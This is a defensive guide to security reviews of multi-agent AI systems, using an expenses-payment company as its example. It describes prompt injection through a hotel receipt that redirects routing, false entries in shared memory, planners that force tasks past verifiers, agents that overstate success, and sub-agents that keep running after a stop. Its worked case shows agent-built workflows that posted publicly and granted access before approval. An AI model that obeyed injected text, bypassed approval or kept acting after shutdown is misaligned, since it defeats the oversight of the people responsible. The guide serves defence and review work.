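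Narrow tokens also don't prevent harm that builds up across many permitted actions. If the company pays claims under £100 automatically, ten tokens of £90 each allow £900 to be paid out without approval. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt make a similar point about attackers who split a harmful task among agents that each comply with the rules. The remedy is to keep a running total for each claimant where no agent can reset it.

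### 5. Can untrusted content influence which agent runs next, and does it keep its origin label?

In many systems, a language model reads the material to be routed and then chooses the next agent. A hotel receipt that contains "policy check complete, send to payments" may cause the expenses assistant to skip the policy checker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit control flows to limit what agents can plan. At the expenses company, this would mean code sends a claim to the payments agent only when the policy checker's result and the manager's approval are both on record. The model could still read the receipt and fill in fields, but it could not choose the payments agent.

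An origin label is data that travels with content and records where it came from and how far it may be trusted. Suppose the company rates its own records 2, employees' text 1 and outsiders' documents 0. Whatever an agent writes should get the lowest rating among the things it has read:

L(output) = min(L(input₁), …, L(inputₙ))

An expenses assistant that has read the company's policy (level 2), an employee's note (level 1) and a hotel's PDF (level 0) can therefore produce only level 0 text, even though it signs the text with its own valid key. The payment code can refuse any bank account number labeled level 0. The software around the model has to attach the label, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may also mislabel its own output. The joint guidance recommends that agents indicate where key parts of a response came from, but for the same reason, this helps human readers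 more than it protects the payment.

The rule is strict, and its main weakness is that almost everything is soon rated 0, even the £62, which comes from a taxi firm's receipt. The company can raise a value's rating after a specific check, such as confirming that it matches the amount the manager approved. Engineers under pressure may instead remove labels in bulk, so the reviewer should ask for a list of every place where the code raises a rating.

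The answer "We filter for prompt injection" should fail because it doesn't cover what happens if the filter misses an injected instruction. Filters can also cause faults. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a firewall that removes some of the context when it cleans up a request between agents, causing a database to return wrong or sensitive data.

### 6. Are approvals gates?

A gate blocks an action until a condition is met, whereas a notification only records that somebody could have objected. An email to the manager about each payment is a notification if the payment goes ahead regardless.

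A timeout can let requests through without human approval, and nobody may notice. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes requests that proceed automatically if nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker can submit one late on Friday and it will run before anyone returns on Monday. The paper recommends rejecting unanswered requests by default. It also describes approval screens that show the first agent's general intention but not that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database. In one example, the button "Schedule follow-up emails" hides five tools, including a query across 50,000 customer records.

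The company can build a gate by tying the approval to the exact action. The manager's screen shows the claim, amount and payee taken from the payment system, and the approval applies only to those values. If an agent later changes any of them, the payment system rejects the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent left to make that choice can decide that none is needed.

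Too many approval gates make people careless. If each claim produces five approval requests and the company handles 40 claims a day, managers have 200 requests to review, which takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. A single gate just before payment reduces this to 20 minutes. Managers can still approve false claims, but they have more time to look at each one.

The joint guidance also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Their approvals add little if all the agents read the same false handoff, so each agent needs evidence from a different source. The agents' refusal also has to be binding. Otherwise, a planning agent can force a task through over a verifier's objections, which Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call a delegation pressure exploit.

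### 7. What memory do the agents share?

The previous map of shared stores shows who can write where. The reviewer also needs to know what a false entry can do, and the simplest way to find out is to add one to a test copy of the system. For example, the policy checker could save the note "claims under £1,000 need no approval". If the payments agent pays an unapproved claim the next day because of that note, it is treating shared memory as authorization, which the messages between agents would not show.

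Stored credentials are a separate danger. Under ASI03, PointGuard AI includes agents that keep credentials or session data that are then misused in later sessions. An assistant that helps the finance director in the morning and a junior employee in the afternoon should not carry over anything that widens its access in either session.

The company can give each task or user a separate memory store, let only one agent write to any store that several agents read, and save an origin label and expiry date with every entry. The strongest rule is that nothing in memory can authorise an action. The payments agent may remember that a claimant prefers email, but it must look up the approval every time.

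Removing a false entry is harder than preventing one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning, so that operators can restore a known good state. If somebody plants a false entry in March and the company finds it in June, restoring the February version also discards three months of legitimate entries. Deleting only the false entry leaves behind any summaries that agents wrote from it. The company can find those only if each entry records which earlier entries it came from.

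### 8. Does stopping a supervisor stop its sub-agents?

Does stopping a supervisor agent also stop its sub-agents? Often it does not, because a sub-agent may run as a separate process with its own credential and continue after the supervisor has stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people be able to interrupt a task while it runs, but they do not address whether the interruption reaches every agent working on the task.

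Recursive shutdown means stopping an agent together with everything it has started, directly or through other agents. The order matters, because a supervisor that sees a worker fail may launch a replacement:

1. The platform blocks new launches and handoffs for the task.
2. It revokes the task's first grant of authority and all the grants derived from it.
3. It stops the supervisor and then each sub-agent, using a record of who launched whom that it keeps outside the agents.
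4. It holds or deletes messages that are still in queues.
5. It lists everything still running under the task's identifier, and a person confirms that the list is empty.

A lease is a backup in case the shutdown command fails to arrive. Each sub-agent must renew its permission to run every 30 seconds, say, or the platform cuts it off. If each agent renews with its parent, three levels of sub-agents could take up to 90 seconds to stop, because each level waits for the one above to expire. If they all renew with a central service, the limit is 30 seconds. At one payment every 20 seconds, four or five more payments could go out in 90 seconds, compared with one or two in 30.

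The company should stop the task rather than a specialist agent that several products share, or one bad expense claim could halt every refund. None of these steps should depend on the model following instructions. They cannot recall money that has already left the bank, and they may not work on a supplier's agents. Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for cases where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules and no single one controls the whole system. In such cases, the expenses company can revoke access it granted, but whether it can stop the supplier's agents depends on the contract.

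OWASP's ASI08, "Cascading Failures", is related but narrower than it looks. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. These block new calls after too many errors or too much activity. This limits how far a fault spreads, but a sub-agent that already has its instructions may keep working.

### 9. Can the logs rebuild the chain?

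Separate logs for each agent are rarely enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an erroneous payment that results from decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. Fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. They recommend a unified audit log of all interactions between agents.

To connect the entries, the platform should create an identifier when the employee submits the claim and attach it to every handoff, tool call and reply. Each entry also needs the sender, receiver, user, token, origin label and version of the prompt in use. A reviewer can then draw the separate graphs of authority and content that Surapani and colleagues recommend.

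Even a small rate of missing entries compounds across handoffs. If each of five handoffs keeps the identifier 98% of the time and the losses are independent, only about 90% of chains (0.98⁵) are complete, and roughly one payment in ten would be untraceable.

Agents should not be able to edit the record of their own actions. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents, denying them write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In practice, a separate collector writes the log entries, and the agents have no credential for it.

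A complete log shows what an agent received and did, but not why it did it. According to the joint guidance, identical prompts can lead to different actions, so a rerun may not reproduce the fault. Complete logs also contain receipts, names and bank details. Storing only a digital fingerprint of each document keeps these details out of the log, but investigators then need to get the original from somewhere else to read the hidden line.

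### 10. Who can change any of this without review?

The other nine answers can become false the day after the review if an engineer can edit a routing rule in a web console. The company should store prompts, routing rules, tool lists, message formats and discovery settings in a version-controlled repository, and the live system should load them only from there. Console access should be read-only, and an automatic check should raise an alarm when the live settings differ from the approved ones.

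The list of who can make changes should include agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, but an agent can achieve the same effect indirectly. If a coding agent can write to the repository that contains the payments agent's prompt, it can change who gets paid without contacting the payments agent.

Two kinds of change are made outside the repository. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, so the company should pin the version where the provider allows it and repeat its tests when the version changes. Somebody will also need to make an urgent change during an outage. An emergency account is acceptable for this if its use alerts the approver and the change expires unless the approver confirms it.

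### What the published frameworks leave out

Five of the ten questions each restate an existing recommendation. The other five extend published advice to handoffs, so that advice only partly supports them.

| Question | Main published basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Links | Australian Signals Directorate: registry of agents | Synthesis: adds permitted pairs |
| 2. Whose authority | ASI03; Australian Signals Directorate's patching example | From sources |
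| 3. Checks on sender and authority | ASI07; Australian Signals Directorate: signing and per-request decisions | From sources |
| 4. Narrowing | ASI03; Australian Signals Directorate: expiry and recorded grants | From sources |
| 5. Routing and origin | Australian Signals Directorate: explicit control flows, trust in data sources | Synthesis: adds labels enforced outside the model |
| 6. Gates | Australian Signals Directorate; *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* | From sources |
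| 7. Shared memory | ASI03; Reid and colleagues: shared files as a channel | Synthesis: adds the test with a false entry |
| 8. Recursive shutdown | ASI08; Australian Signals Directorate: interruption of tasks | Synthesis: adds sub-agents |
| 9. Logs | Australian Signals Directorate: unified audit logs | From sources |
| 10. Unreviewed changes | Australian Signals Directorate: limits on agents' privileges; Reid and colleagues: separation of duties | Synthesis: adds prompts and routing |

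OWASP's list is a good source of risks, but the evidence for them is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the article that announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the risks as the lived experience of early users, but they name an incident or exploit for only six of the ten. The other four include ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08, the three most relevant to handoffs.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* measured how well 16 frameworks cover multi-agent threats. The researchers wrote a technical description of such systems in 86 chapters and used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats, which a certified professional reviewed. They scored each framework against 193 main threats on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. The lowest averages were 1.231 for non-determinism (the same input can lead to different actions)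 and 1.340 for data leakage. Five threats appeared in no framework. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest overall, at 65.3%, and also led in the design phase, which makes it a sensible starting point for an architecture review.

The paper states that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. This cannot be true if the 65.3% measures coverage in the same way, because an overall average cannot exceed every category average that contributes to it. The scale may run from 1 to 3, with the percentage calculated as a share of the maximum score. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the expected minimum of 2, and it would have earned only 48% of the points available above the lowest score. The low scores elsewhere are partly due to the method, because the researchers told the model to propose threats that differ from those facing single AI systems, and many of the frameworks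 predate that concern. A high score shows that a document addresses a threat, but the document's advice may still not work.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared OWASP's earlier guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems with research on multi-agent security. The guide uses MAESTRO, a framework for finding threats in each layer of a system. They proposed adding 17 classes of threat. By their assessment, the guide did not cover 10 of these and partly covered the other 7. These counts don't measure the guide's overall coverage, because a list of proposed additions leaves out whatever the guide already covers well. Their work included no experiments and came before the Top 10.

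Their list is more useful for the kind of threat it adds to the guide. The guide did not model unclear access boundaries in delegation or a planner that overrides a verifier. It covered deception by compromised or impostor agents, but not an agent in a valid role that overstates its success to another agent. These faults arise between components that may each work correctly, so a team can complete every MAESTRO layer and still need to follow one request from the employee's receipt to the bank.

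## When the questions are asked, and what counts as an answer

The expenses company has AI systems besides the one that pays claims, and most do not need all ten questions. A chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday policy, for example, has no other agent to instruct. Putting it through the full review would use up the reviewers' time and lead product teams to avoid the reviewers. The company therefore has to decide which systems to review, when to review them again and which answers to accept.

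### Sorting systems at intake

Intake is the point at which a product team tells security staff about a new system. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to sort it:

1. Can any agent act on work that another agent gives it, through a message, a shared store or a vendor's default?
2. Can an agent that receives such work do something the original requester could not do directly, such as pay money or read restricted records?
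3. Does any agent read text written by somebody who could not make the request themselves?
4. Can an agent bring in another agent that the designers did not assign to that step, or create a new one?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the system needs only the company's ordinary security reviews. If it is yes, the system gets a short review when at most one of the other answers is yes, and a full review when two or three are. "Don't know" counts as yes, because otherwise a team that had never opened the platform's settings would get the lightest review.

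| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for holiday policy | No | – | – | – | No extra review |
| Router that passes staff questions to a travel or payroll specialist | Yes | No | No | No | Short |
| Pipeline that reads suppliers' brochures and drafts a summary | Yes | No | Yes | No | Short |
| Expenses assistant and payments agent on a fixed route | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Full |
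| Research agents that recruit one another and read the web | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Full |

These cut-offs are a judgement, and a company that holds medical records might give a full review to any system where the answer to question 2 is yes. The short review covers three of the ten architecture questions: which agents can call which, whose authority the called agent acts on, and who can change these arrangements without review. It is mainly meant to confirm that the intake answers are true and likely to stay true.

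In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, also recommends sorting agents by risk. She would use continuous adversarial testing and stronger review gates for agents with access to sensitive data or production systems, and standard controls and periodic sampling for the rest. However, she sorts agents individually. The expenses assistant cannot move money, so it could end up in the lower tier even though its messages cause payments. Sorting the connected system as a whole avoids this.

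#### Why a fixed pipeline needs less

In the router-and-specialist systems Reid and colleagues found in customer service, often only one agent is active at a time. The router passes on the whole original context, so the specialist does not have to rely on a summary. Reid and colleagues see little room for misunderstanding or other multi-agent failures in this design. A reviewer can also list every possible sequence of agents in advance and run each one.

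When agents can recruit one another, the sequence depends on what the models do during the task. They may exchange several messages and adapt to each other's output. According to Reid and colleagues, the resulting faults often take time to develop, and single question-and-answer tests generally can't identify them.

A fixed pipeline gives less protection against deliberate misuse. If the expenses assistant passed the whole context to the payments agent, it would also pass on the hidden line in the hotel receipt. The unapproved £900 claim followed a fixed route too. A fixed pipeline can therefore need full review because of the answers to questions 2 and 3.

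### Review triggers and how to detect them

A review trigger is a defined event that requires a first or repeat review. The company has to detect these events itself, since engineers may not report them.

At the end of each review, the company can save a copy of the agents, links, tools, stores, model versions, prompts and platform settings that the reviewers examined. A program can then export the same information from the live system every night and report any differences. For changes made in the code repository, an automatic check can block the release until somebody records a review.

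| Trigger | How to detect it | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | An unfamiliar identifier in the platform's list of agents or the list of service accounts | The four intake questions |
| New delegation link | A change in sub-agent lists or team membership, or a new pair of agents in the handoff log | Whose authority the receiver acts on |
| New write tool | A new permission to create, change, send or delete something | Every existing link into that agent |
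| New memory store | New access to a database, folder or search index | Who can write to it, and what a false entry does |
| New model or version | A different model name in the provider's replies or bills, or changed results on a fixed set of tests | Tests with false requests |
| Changed prompt | A live prompt whose digital fingerprint differs from the approved one | Tests with false requests |
| Changed vendor default | A difference in the exported settings, or a changed result in a test with dummy agents | The grid of links |

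The handoff log shows a link only after an agent has used it. The exported settings can show the link earlier, but only if the platform reports it, so the company needs both records.

Most prompt edits should not require a meeting. Wang suggests automatically running a predefined set of attacks after model updates, prompt changes and new agent configurations, and having experts investigate only meaningful differences in the results. For the payments agent, the set could include an unapproved claim, an approved claim with a changed bank account and a receipt with a hidden instruction. An edit to a greeting that changes none of the results needs no discussion. But the edit that let the agent pay any claim "that the expenses assistant has checked" should fail the unapproved-claim test.

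Automatic tests repeat only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so a person needs to consider whether a new write tool makes a different attack possible. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends updating the threat model (the list of likely attacks on a system) whenever a feature changes. It suggests that AI draft the data-flow diagram and candidate threats for experts to review. Both recommendations are the firm's opinion, but the drafts would save reviewers from starting from scratch each time.

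### Platforms that customers can configure but not inspect

On some vendor platforms, the customer can change the settings but cannot read the code that chooses the next agent. The reviewer can still learn a lot by testing the platform from outside.

For this test, the company creates two dummy agents in a test copy of the platform. It gives one a task it cannot complete alone. The other has the tool the task needs, which only writes a line to a log. If the line appears, the first agent has recruited the second. The company repeats the test with each setting that should prevent this, and again after every vendor update.

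If no line appears, the link may still be open, because the model may not have looked for help that time or might have done so if the task were worded differently. The reviewer should keep the link marked as possible unless something outside the model blocks it. For example, putting agents in different teams would remove one of the three conditions for recruitment in Now Assist, though the company would still need to confirm that the separation works.

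The company should also ask the vendor to state in writing which components connect agents and how it will announce changes to them. If the vendor provides neither a settings export nor handoff logs, the reviewer should assume that any agent on the platform can instruct any other. That level of access may be acceptable for agents that answer questions about travel policy. For payments, the company should keep the bank credential off the platform and have its own payment service check each claim.

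Evidence from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggests that customers should not rely on vendors to announce changes. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* reports on more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Most of these firms did not track third-party changes effectively, and they said that suppliers often failed to tell customers about them. Across all regulated firms, changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents reported to the FCA that year. The review covered ordinary technology rather than AI agents, so it is only an analogy, but a changed discovery setting would be at least as easy to miss.

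### Grades of evidence

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, a presentation by Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), lists four questions that practitioners often use to organise threat modelling. The last is "Did we do a good enough job?" For a review of agent handoffs, the answer depends largely on the evidence the team provides. The table grades four kinds of evidence that the payments agent will not pay without a manager's approval.

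| Grade | Example | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The product manager says the agent pays only approved claims | What the team intends | Nobody may have checked |
| Diagram | A drawing shows an approvals lookup before payment | What somebody designed | The live system may have another route |
| Setting | An export of the live rule requires an approval number | How the team configured that route | The rule may accept an invented number |
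| Test of the assembled system | With all six agents connected, a false claim enters as a receipt and no payment follows | What the system did on that occasion | Different wording or a later change may produce a different result |

A statement is enough to answer a question about purpose, such as why two agents need a link. In a full review, the team should have to test any control meant to stop an action.

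The test has to include the whole system because agents that are safe individually can fail in combination, as Reid and colleagues point out. They recommend assembling the agents in the configuration the company will deploy, starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers then introduce faults, such as a missing sub-agent, a corrupted handoff or two tools that contradict each other, and record whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that current methods rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between the test and real use.

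One successful test is weak evidence if the result depends on a model, since a model can behave differently the next time. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a success, the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time. Reducing that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and the limit applies only to the attacks the testers tried. A lookup written in ordinary code should give the same result every time, so a few runs for each kind of false claim may be enough. This is a practical reason to put the decisive check outside the model.

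The company can also test its human approvers. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known-bad cases into the approval queue and measuring how many the approvers catch under their normal workload. Suppose the company submits ten false claims with payment disabled, and managers reject seven. The approval step is a gate, but it would have let three of the ten false claims through.

This grading is a practical proposal without experimental support. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), which describes a planned experiment, reports that none of the earlier empirical studies of threat analysis it cites had investigated how to help people judge whether a suspected threat is valid.

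### Launch conditions and exceptions

The company should keep its list of conditions that block a launch short, so that teams take each one seriously. For the expenses system, it could require that reviewers have examined every live link leading to a write tool, that no false request in the test set causes a payment, and that the person assigned to stop the payments agent has stopped it at least once. Less serious gaps, such as a log that omits the prompt version, can go through as exceptions.

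An exception should describe the weakness, the links it affects and any temporary limit on them. It should also give an expiry date and name the person who accepts the risk (at this company, the finance director). For example, if origin labels are not ready at launch, the company could limit the payments agent to 20 payments a day, of up to £100 each, for 30 days. Even if every payment were false and nobody noticed, the loss could not exceed 20 × £100 × 30 = £60,000. The finance director can judge that figure more easily than a rating of "medium risk".

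When the exception expires, the link should close unless the finance director has renewed it. If expiry only triggers a reminder email, the exception may last for years. Closing the link would delay honest claims too, so the company should warn the product team two weeks before and be ready to pay claims by hand. If the director keeps renewing an exception, the company should review it as a permanent decision.

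These conditions work best when reviewers can list what a system might do. Reid and colleagues describe general-purpose agents whose possible activities are too varied to list. Risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour they cannot characterise, so many of these systems never get beyond experiments. Companies usually respond by restricting what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of assessing an agent like an apprentice, with evidence of its fitness accumulating over time.

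A staged launch would apply that idea to the expenses system. The company could start with ten employees and a £50 limit, then expand after 500 claims without a false payment. It should also submit false test claims at every stage, because honest claims do not test the controls.

### Measures that show whether reviews keep up

The most useful measure is the share of live links that reviewers have examined in their current form:

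Coverage = reviewed live links ÷ all live links

After the expenses company closes the links between specialists, it has ten live links. If reviewers have examined all ten, coverage is 100%. If somebody then switches agent discovery back on, all 30 links are live and coverage falls to 33%. The company will see that fall only if it counts live links from the platform itself, because a count based on the review records would still give 100%.

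Coverage gives the same weight to a link to the currency converter as to one that can cause a payment, so the company should also report coverage separately for links that lead to write tools. Other useful measures are the time between a new link's appearance and its review, the number of expired exceptions still in use, and the share of false test requests that get through. The number of completed reviews is less useful, because it rises even when reviewers approve everything.

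A company should also know how often a review changes a design. In the FCA's sample, boards that approve significant technology changes accepted over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none in 2019. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide effective assurance. A high approval rate can also mean that teams fix problems before asking for approval, so the company should count both rejections and fixes made because of a review.

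### Box-ticking and delay

Critics can reasonably argue that standard questions become routine. After a few reviews, a team has a stock answer to each question, the reviewer has learned to accept it, and the product still waits a week for approval.

Research on software delivery supports part of this objection. *Streamlining change approval* summarises 2019 findings from the research programme DORA. Formal approval by people outside the team slowed delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also encourages teams to release larger batches less often, which can make each release riskier. DORA recommends peer review during development, supported by automated tests, and warns against treating all changes the same.

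The FCA's figures are less clear. Major changes generally received more scrutiny, yet 3.8% of them caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Firms attributed the higher rate to the complexity of major changes, so it doesn't show that the scrutiny was useless. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionately fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements.

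These measures are poor at detecting false payments, which can occur while the service appears to be working normally. DORA's findings are a good reason not to send every prompt edit to a committee, but weak evidence about whether someone outside the team should examine who can cause a payment.

#### Does a checklist help reviewers find flaws?

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested security instructions and checklists in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them software engineers. Each reviewed a code change with two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting passwords. One group received no security instructions. The other three groups were told to look for security problems, and two of them also received a checklist. One of these checklists covered security in general, and the other was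 tailored to the change and its flaws.

| Group | Participants | Found error-message flaw | Found password flaw | Share of all planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| Also given a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| Also given a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

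The last column combines the two flaws. The paper prints 61% for the password flaw in the tailored-checklist group, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Braz and colleagues report that security instructions made participants eight times as likely to find a flaw, but this is an odds ratio. The share of flaws found rose by a factor of about 4.5, from 12% to 54% across the three instructed groups.

Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the instruction alone. The comparison had 117 participants, which may be too few to detect a modest benefit. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it. The results also may not apply to architecture reviews, where reviewers can question the team and test the system. Still, the experiment suggests that assigning somebody to look for a security problem matters more than perfecting the checklist.

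Three participants in the group without instructions said finding the password flaw was not their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." The expenses company's reviewers could have assumed the same about the routing rule.

#### Do standard methods cover AI systems?

The most common threat modelling method is STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, a blog post about a community survey, 88% of respondents included STRIDE in their company's approach. People who respond to such a survey are probably more committed to threat modelling than most.

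In the usual version of STRIDE, analysts draw the system and consider which kinds of threat apply to each element. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) attributes the method's rigour to this matching. But an analyst who considers each agent separately may never follow one instruction through all of them, as may also happen with MAESTRO's layers. A variant of STRIDE examines interactions instead of elements, which may help if the drawing shows every link.

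Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, compared Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool with ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses a language model. They applied both to two practice applications with 70 known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's tool identified threats covering 39 of these (56%) and ThreMoLIA 65 (93%). ThreMoLIA covered all ten vulnerabilities that involved an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

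ThreMoLIA's total includes the combined results of two versions with different prompts on the larger application, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once. An expert decided whether each threat matched a vulnerability, and the score did not penalise irrelevant threats. The study did not test handoffs between agents, but it does show that a conventional review can perform well on familiar flaws and still miss an entire AI feature. This supports adding specific questions to the standard method.

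#### Does threat modelling help in practice?

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two teams of industry experts analyse a system for updating vehicle software from a phone. A team of three used STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. A team of four began with the most important assets and the harm that could come to them, and found twice as many high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The teams showed no difference in productivity or in how soon they found important threats. The study had only seven participants, and the second team had an extra member, so the result may reflect the people more than the method. The study modestly supports an intake test that starts with what an agent could do.

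*The Battle for New York* describes a larger field study, run in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues spent an hour training 25 of its staff in a method for identifying the asset a goal most depends on and planning how to defend it. In individual sessions afterwards, participants took about 37 minutes on average to produce a plan using the method. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to implement immediately. A month later, 20 participants reported using the method's ideas in their daily work.

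Over 120 days, defences from these plans blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. They also led staff to fix three flaws in public web servers. The study had no comparison group, so the staff might have made some of these improvements anyway. Some of the blocked attempts might also have been harmless. The participants were volunteers, and the leaders who judged the plans worked for the same organisation. Even so, the study is good evidence that a short exercise can lead to practical changes.

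Threat modelling can be hard to adopt. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier case study of five agile projects at one company, which identified 21 challenges to threat modelling with STRIDE.

None of these studies tested questions about trust between agents. Their results favour a short review by someone looking for a specific harm, and give little reason to expect a longer form to help much. The expenses company can make stock answers less useful by changing the false requests for each review. A team that has prepared for an unapproved £900 claim may not have considered a request that pairs a real claim number with someone else's bank account.

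### Building safe defaults into a shared platform

The company could avoid many reviews by making the safe setup the default. Wang argues that platforms should provide isolated tool execution, narrow and short-lived credentials, run-time policy enforcement, and full audit logs, so that each team doesn't have to build them. DORA also recommends building security controls into the platform and development tools instead of checking them manually. Engineers would then have these protections even if they were in a hurry and forgot to request a review.

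For the expenses company, suitable defaults could settle much of the routine work:

| Platform default | What it settles | What a reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot find one another unless somebody adds a link | Accidental links | Whether each requested link should exist |
| Credentials cover one task and expire | Broad or lasting access | Which actions the task needs |
| Handoffs use fixed fields | Unexpected instructions in free text | Which fields an outsider can influence |
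| Stopping an agent also stops its sub-agents | Agents that keep running after a stop | What to do about actions already completed |
| The platform records every handoff | Missing log entries | Whether somebody can use the log to explain a payment |

The defaults do not protect agents on other vendors' platforms, and teams will request exceptions when a default gets in their way.

Evidence for the platform approach is limited too. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term studies yet compare incident rates under technically specific frameworks with those under broader governance. He expects specific controls to work better, by analogy with the benefits of multi-factor login. He co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on structured AI security controls.

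A shared platform would still be worthwhile for a company with several agent products because it saves work. If 12 products all need a full review of ten questions each, reviewers have to give 120 answers. If the platform settles four of the questions in the same way for every product, reviewers can answer those once and the other six for each product, which makes 4 + 12 × 6 = 76 answers. They can spend the time saved on tests with false requests.

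One wrong default in the shared platform affects all 12 products. Any change to a default should therefore trigger a review of the platform, and the platform team should run every product's false-request tests before releasing the change.

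## A worked review of a customer operations system

In March 2026 a security practitioner had a coding agent build the same customer operations system twice, once in CrewAI and once in LangGraph, two toolkits for connecting agents. *The Insecure Agent Workflow Layer*, the practitioner's account, gives enough detail to apply several of the architecture questions to both builds. Both systems summarised tickets, drafted reasonable emails to customers and looked up existing approvals. But one published a message, and the other granted access, while the approval was still pending.

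### The specification and the two builds

The author gave the coding agent, GPT-5.4 running in the Windsurf code editor, a specification for a workflow layer on top of an internal app. The app already held tickets, incidents, accounts, approvals, documents and audit logs, and it could send email and post to channels. The new layer had to sort tickets, communicate about incidents, handle access requests and reply to customers, using five internal roles. Every tool for reading records let the caller choose a raw or redacted view.

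The specification required "destination-aware review" for posts to the public status channel, and access grants "should support an approval path". Neither phrase requires the action to wait for a decision. A system that creates an approval request and then proceeds without waiting for an answer arguably satisfies the second. A reviewer who read the specification before the agent wrote any code could have prevented this by adding one sentence, such as "the app refuses a public post unless a named person has approved this exact text".

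In the CrewAI build, a central engine classifies each request, collects every ticket, note and document that might be relevant, and passes them all to specialist agents. The LangGraph build divides the work into five steps, called nodes. Its support node collects the records, and its communications node chooses a destination, requests approval and sends the message. The review found the LangGraph build easier to inspect but not meaningfully safer.

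The evidence is limited because one person wrote the specification, ran the tests and interpreted the results, using made-up records. The same coding agent wrote both builds, so a flaw they share may come from how that agent writes code. The account describes individual runs and gives no failure rates, so it can show that a flaw exists in these builds but not how common it is elsewhere. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a similar comparison. It built the same application in CrewAI and AutoGen, attacked both versions in the same ways, and traced most of the weaknesses to design and configuration rather than the frameworks.

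### A conventional review it might have passed

The review in this table is constructed. Nobody carried it out, but each entry matches something the author reports.

| Area | What the reviewer confirms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| API | The workflow reads and changes records through the app's existing interface | Pass |
| Data protection | Every read tool offers a redacted view | Pass |
| Access control | The workflow looks for an existing approval and records a justification for each grant | Pass |
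| Approvals | The workflow creates approval requests for public posts and access grants | Pass |
| Classification | Outgoing messages carry a classification label | Pass |
| Origin | Stored documents and comments carry a trust level | Pass |
| Audit | The app records approvals, messages and grants | Pass |

A reviewer could confirm most of these entries by reading the code and looking at the database. The entries show that each control exists, but not that it affects what the workflow does.

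### Approvals that did not hold anything back

The sixth architecture question is whether actions wait for approval. In the LangGraph build, the communications node created an approval request at 19:41:25 and posted the message to the public status channel at 19:41:29, while the approval was still pending. The CrewAI build made the same mistake with access. It found a pending request, created a second one and granted the access immediately.

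If a manager had approved the request that evening, an auditor could easily have missed that the message was published first. The records would show an approved request and a published message, and only the timestamps would show their order. A company with a live system can check for this with little effort by listing every protected action that has no recorded approval or was approved only afterwards.

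The application security team could have caught the public post before launch by leaving one test request undecided. The identity team could have run the same test with an access grant.

#### Adding a pause

Both frameworks can pause a workflow for a human decision, so the obvious fix is to add a pause between the request and the action. This is easy to get wrong in LangGraph. According to LangChain, the company behind it, a resumed workflow restarts the whole node in which it paused. A pause in the middle of the communications node would therefore create a second approval request when the workflow resumes. A general error handler around the pause can also intercept it, so the workflow never stops.

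The company should put the request, the pause and the post in separate nodes. When another system stores the approval, as it does here, LangChain also advises treating resumption only as a sign that the operator has returned. The workflow should then look up the approval and pause again if it is still pending.

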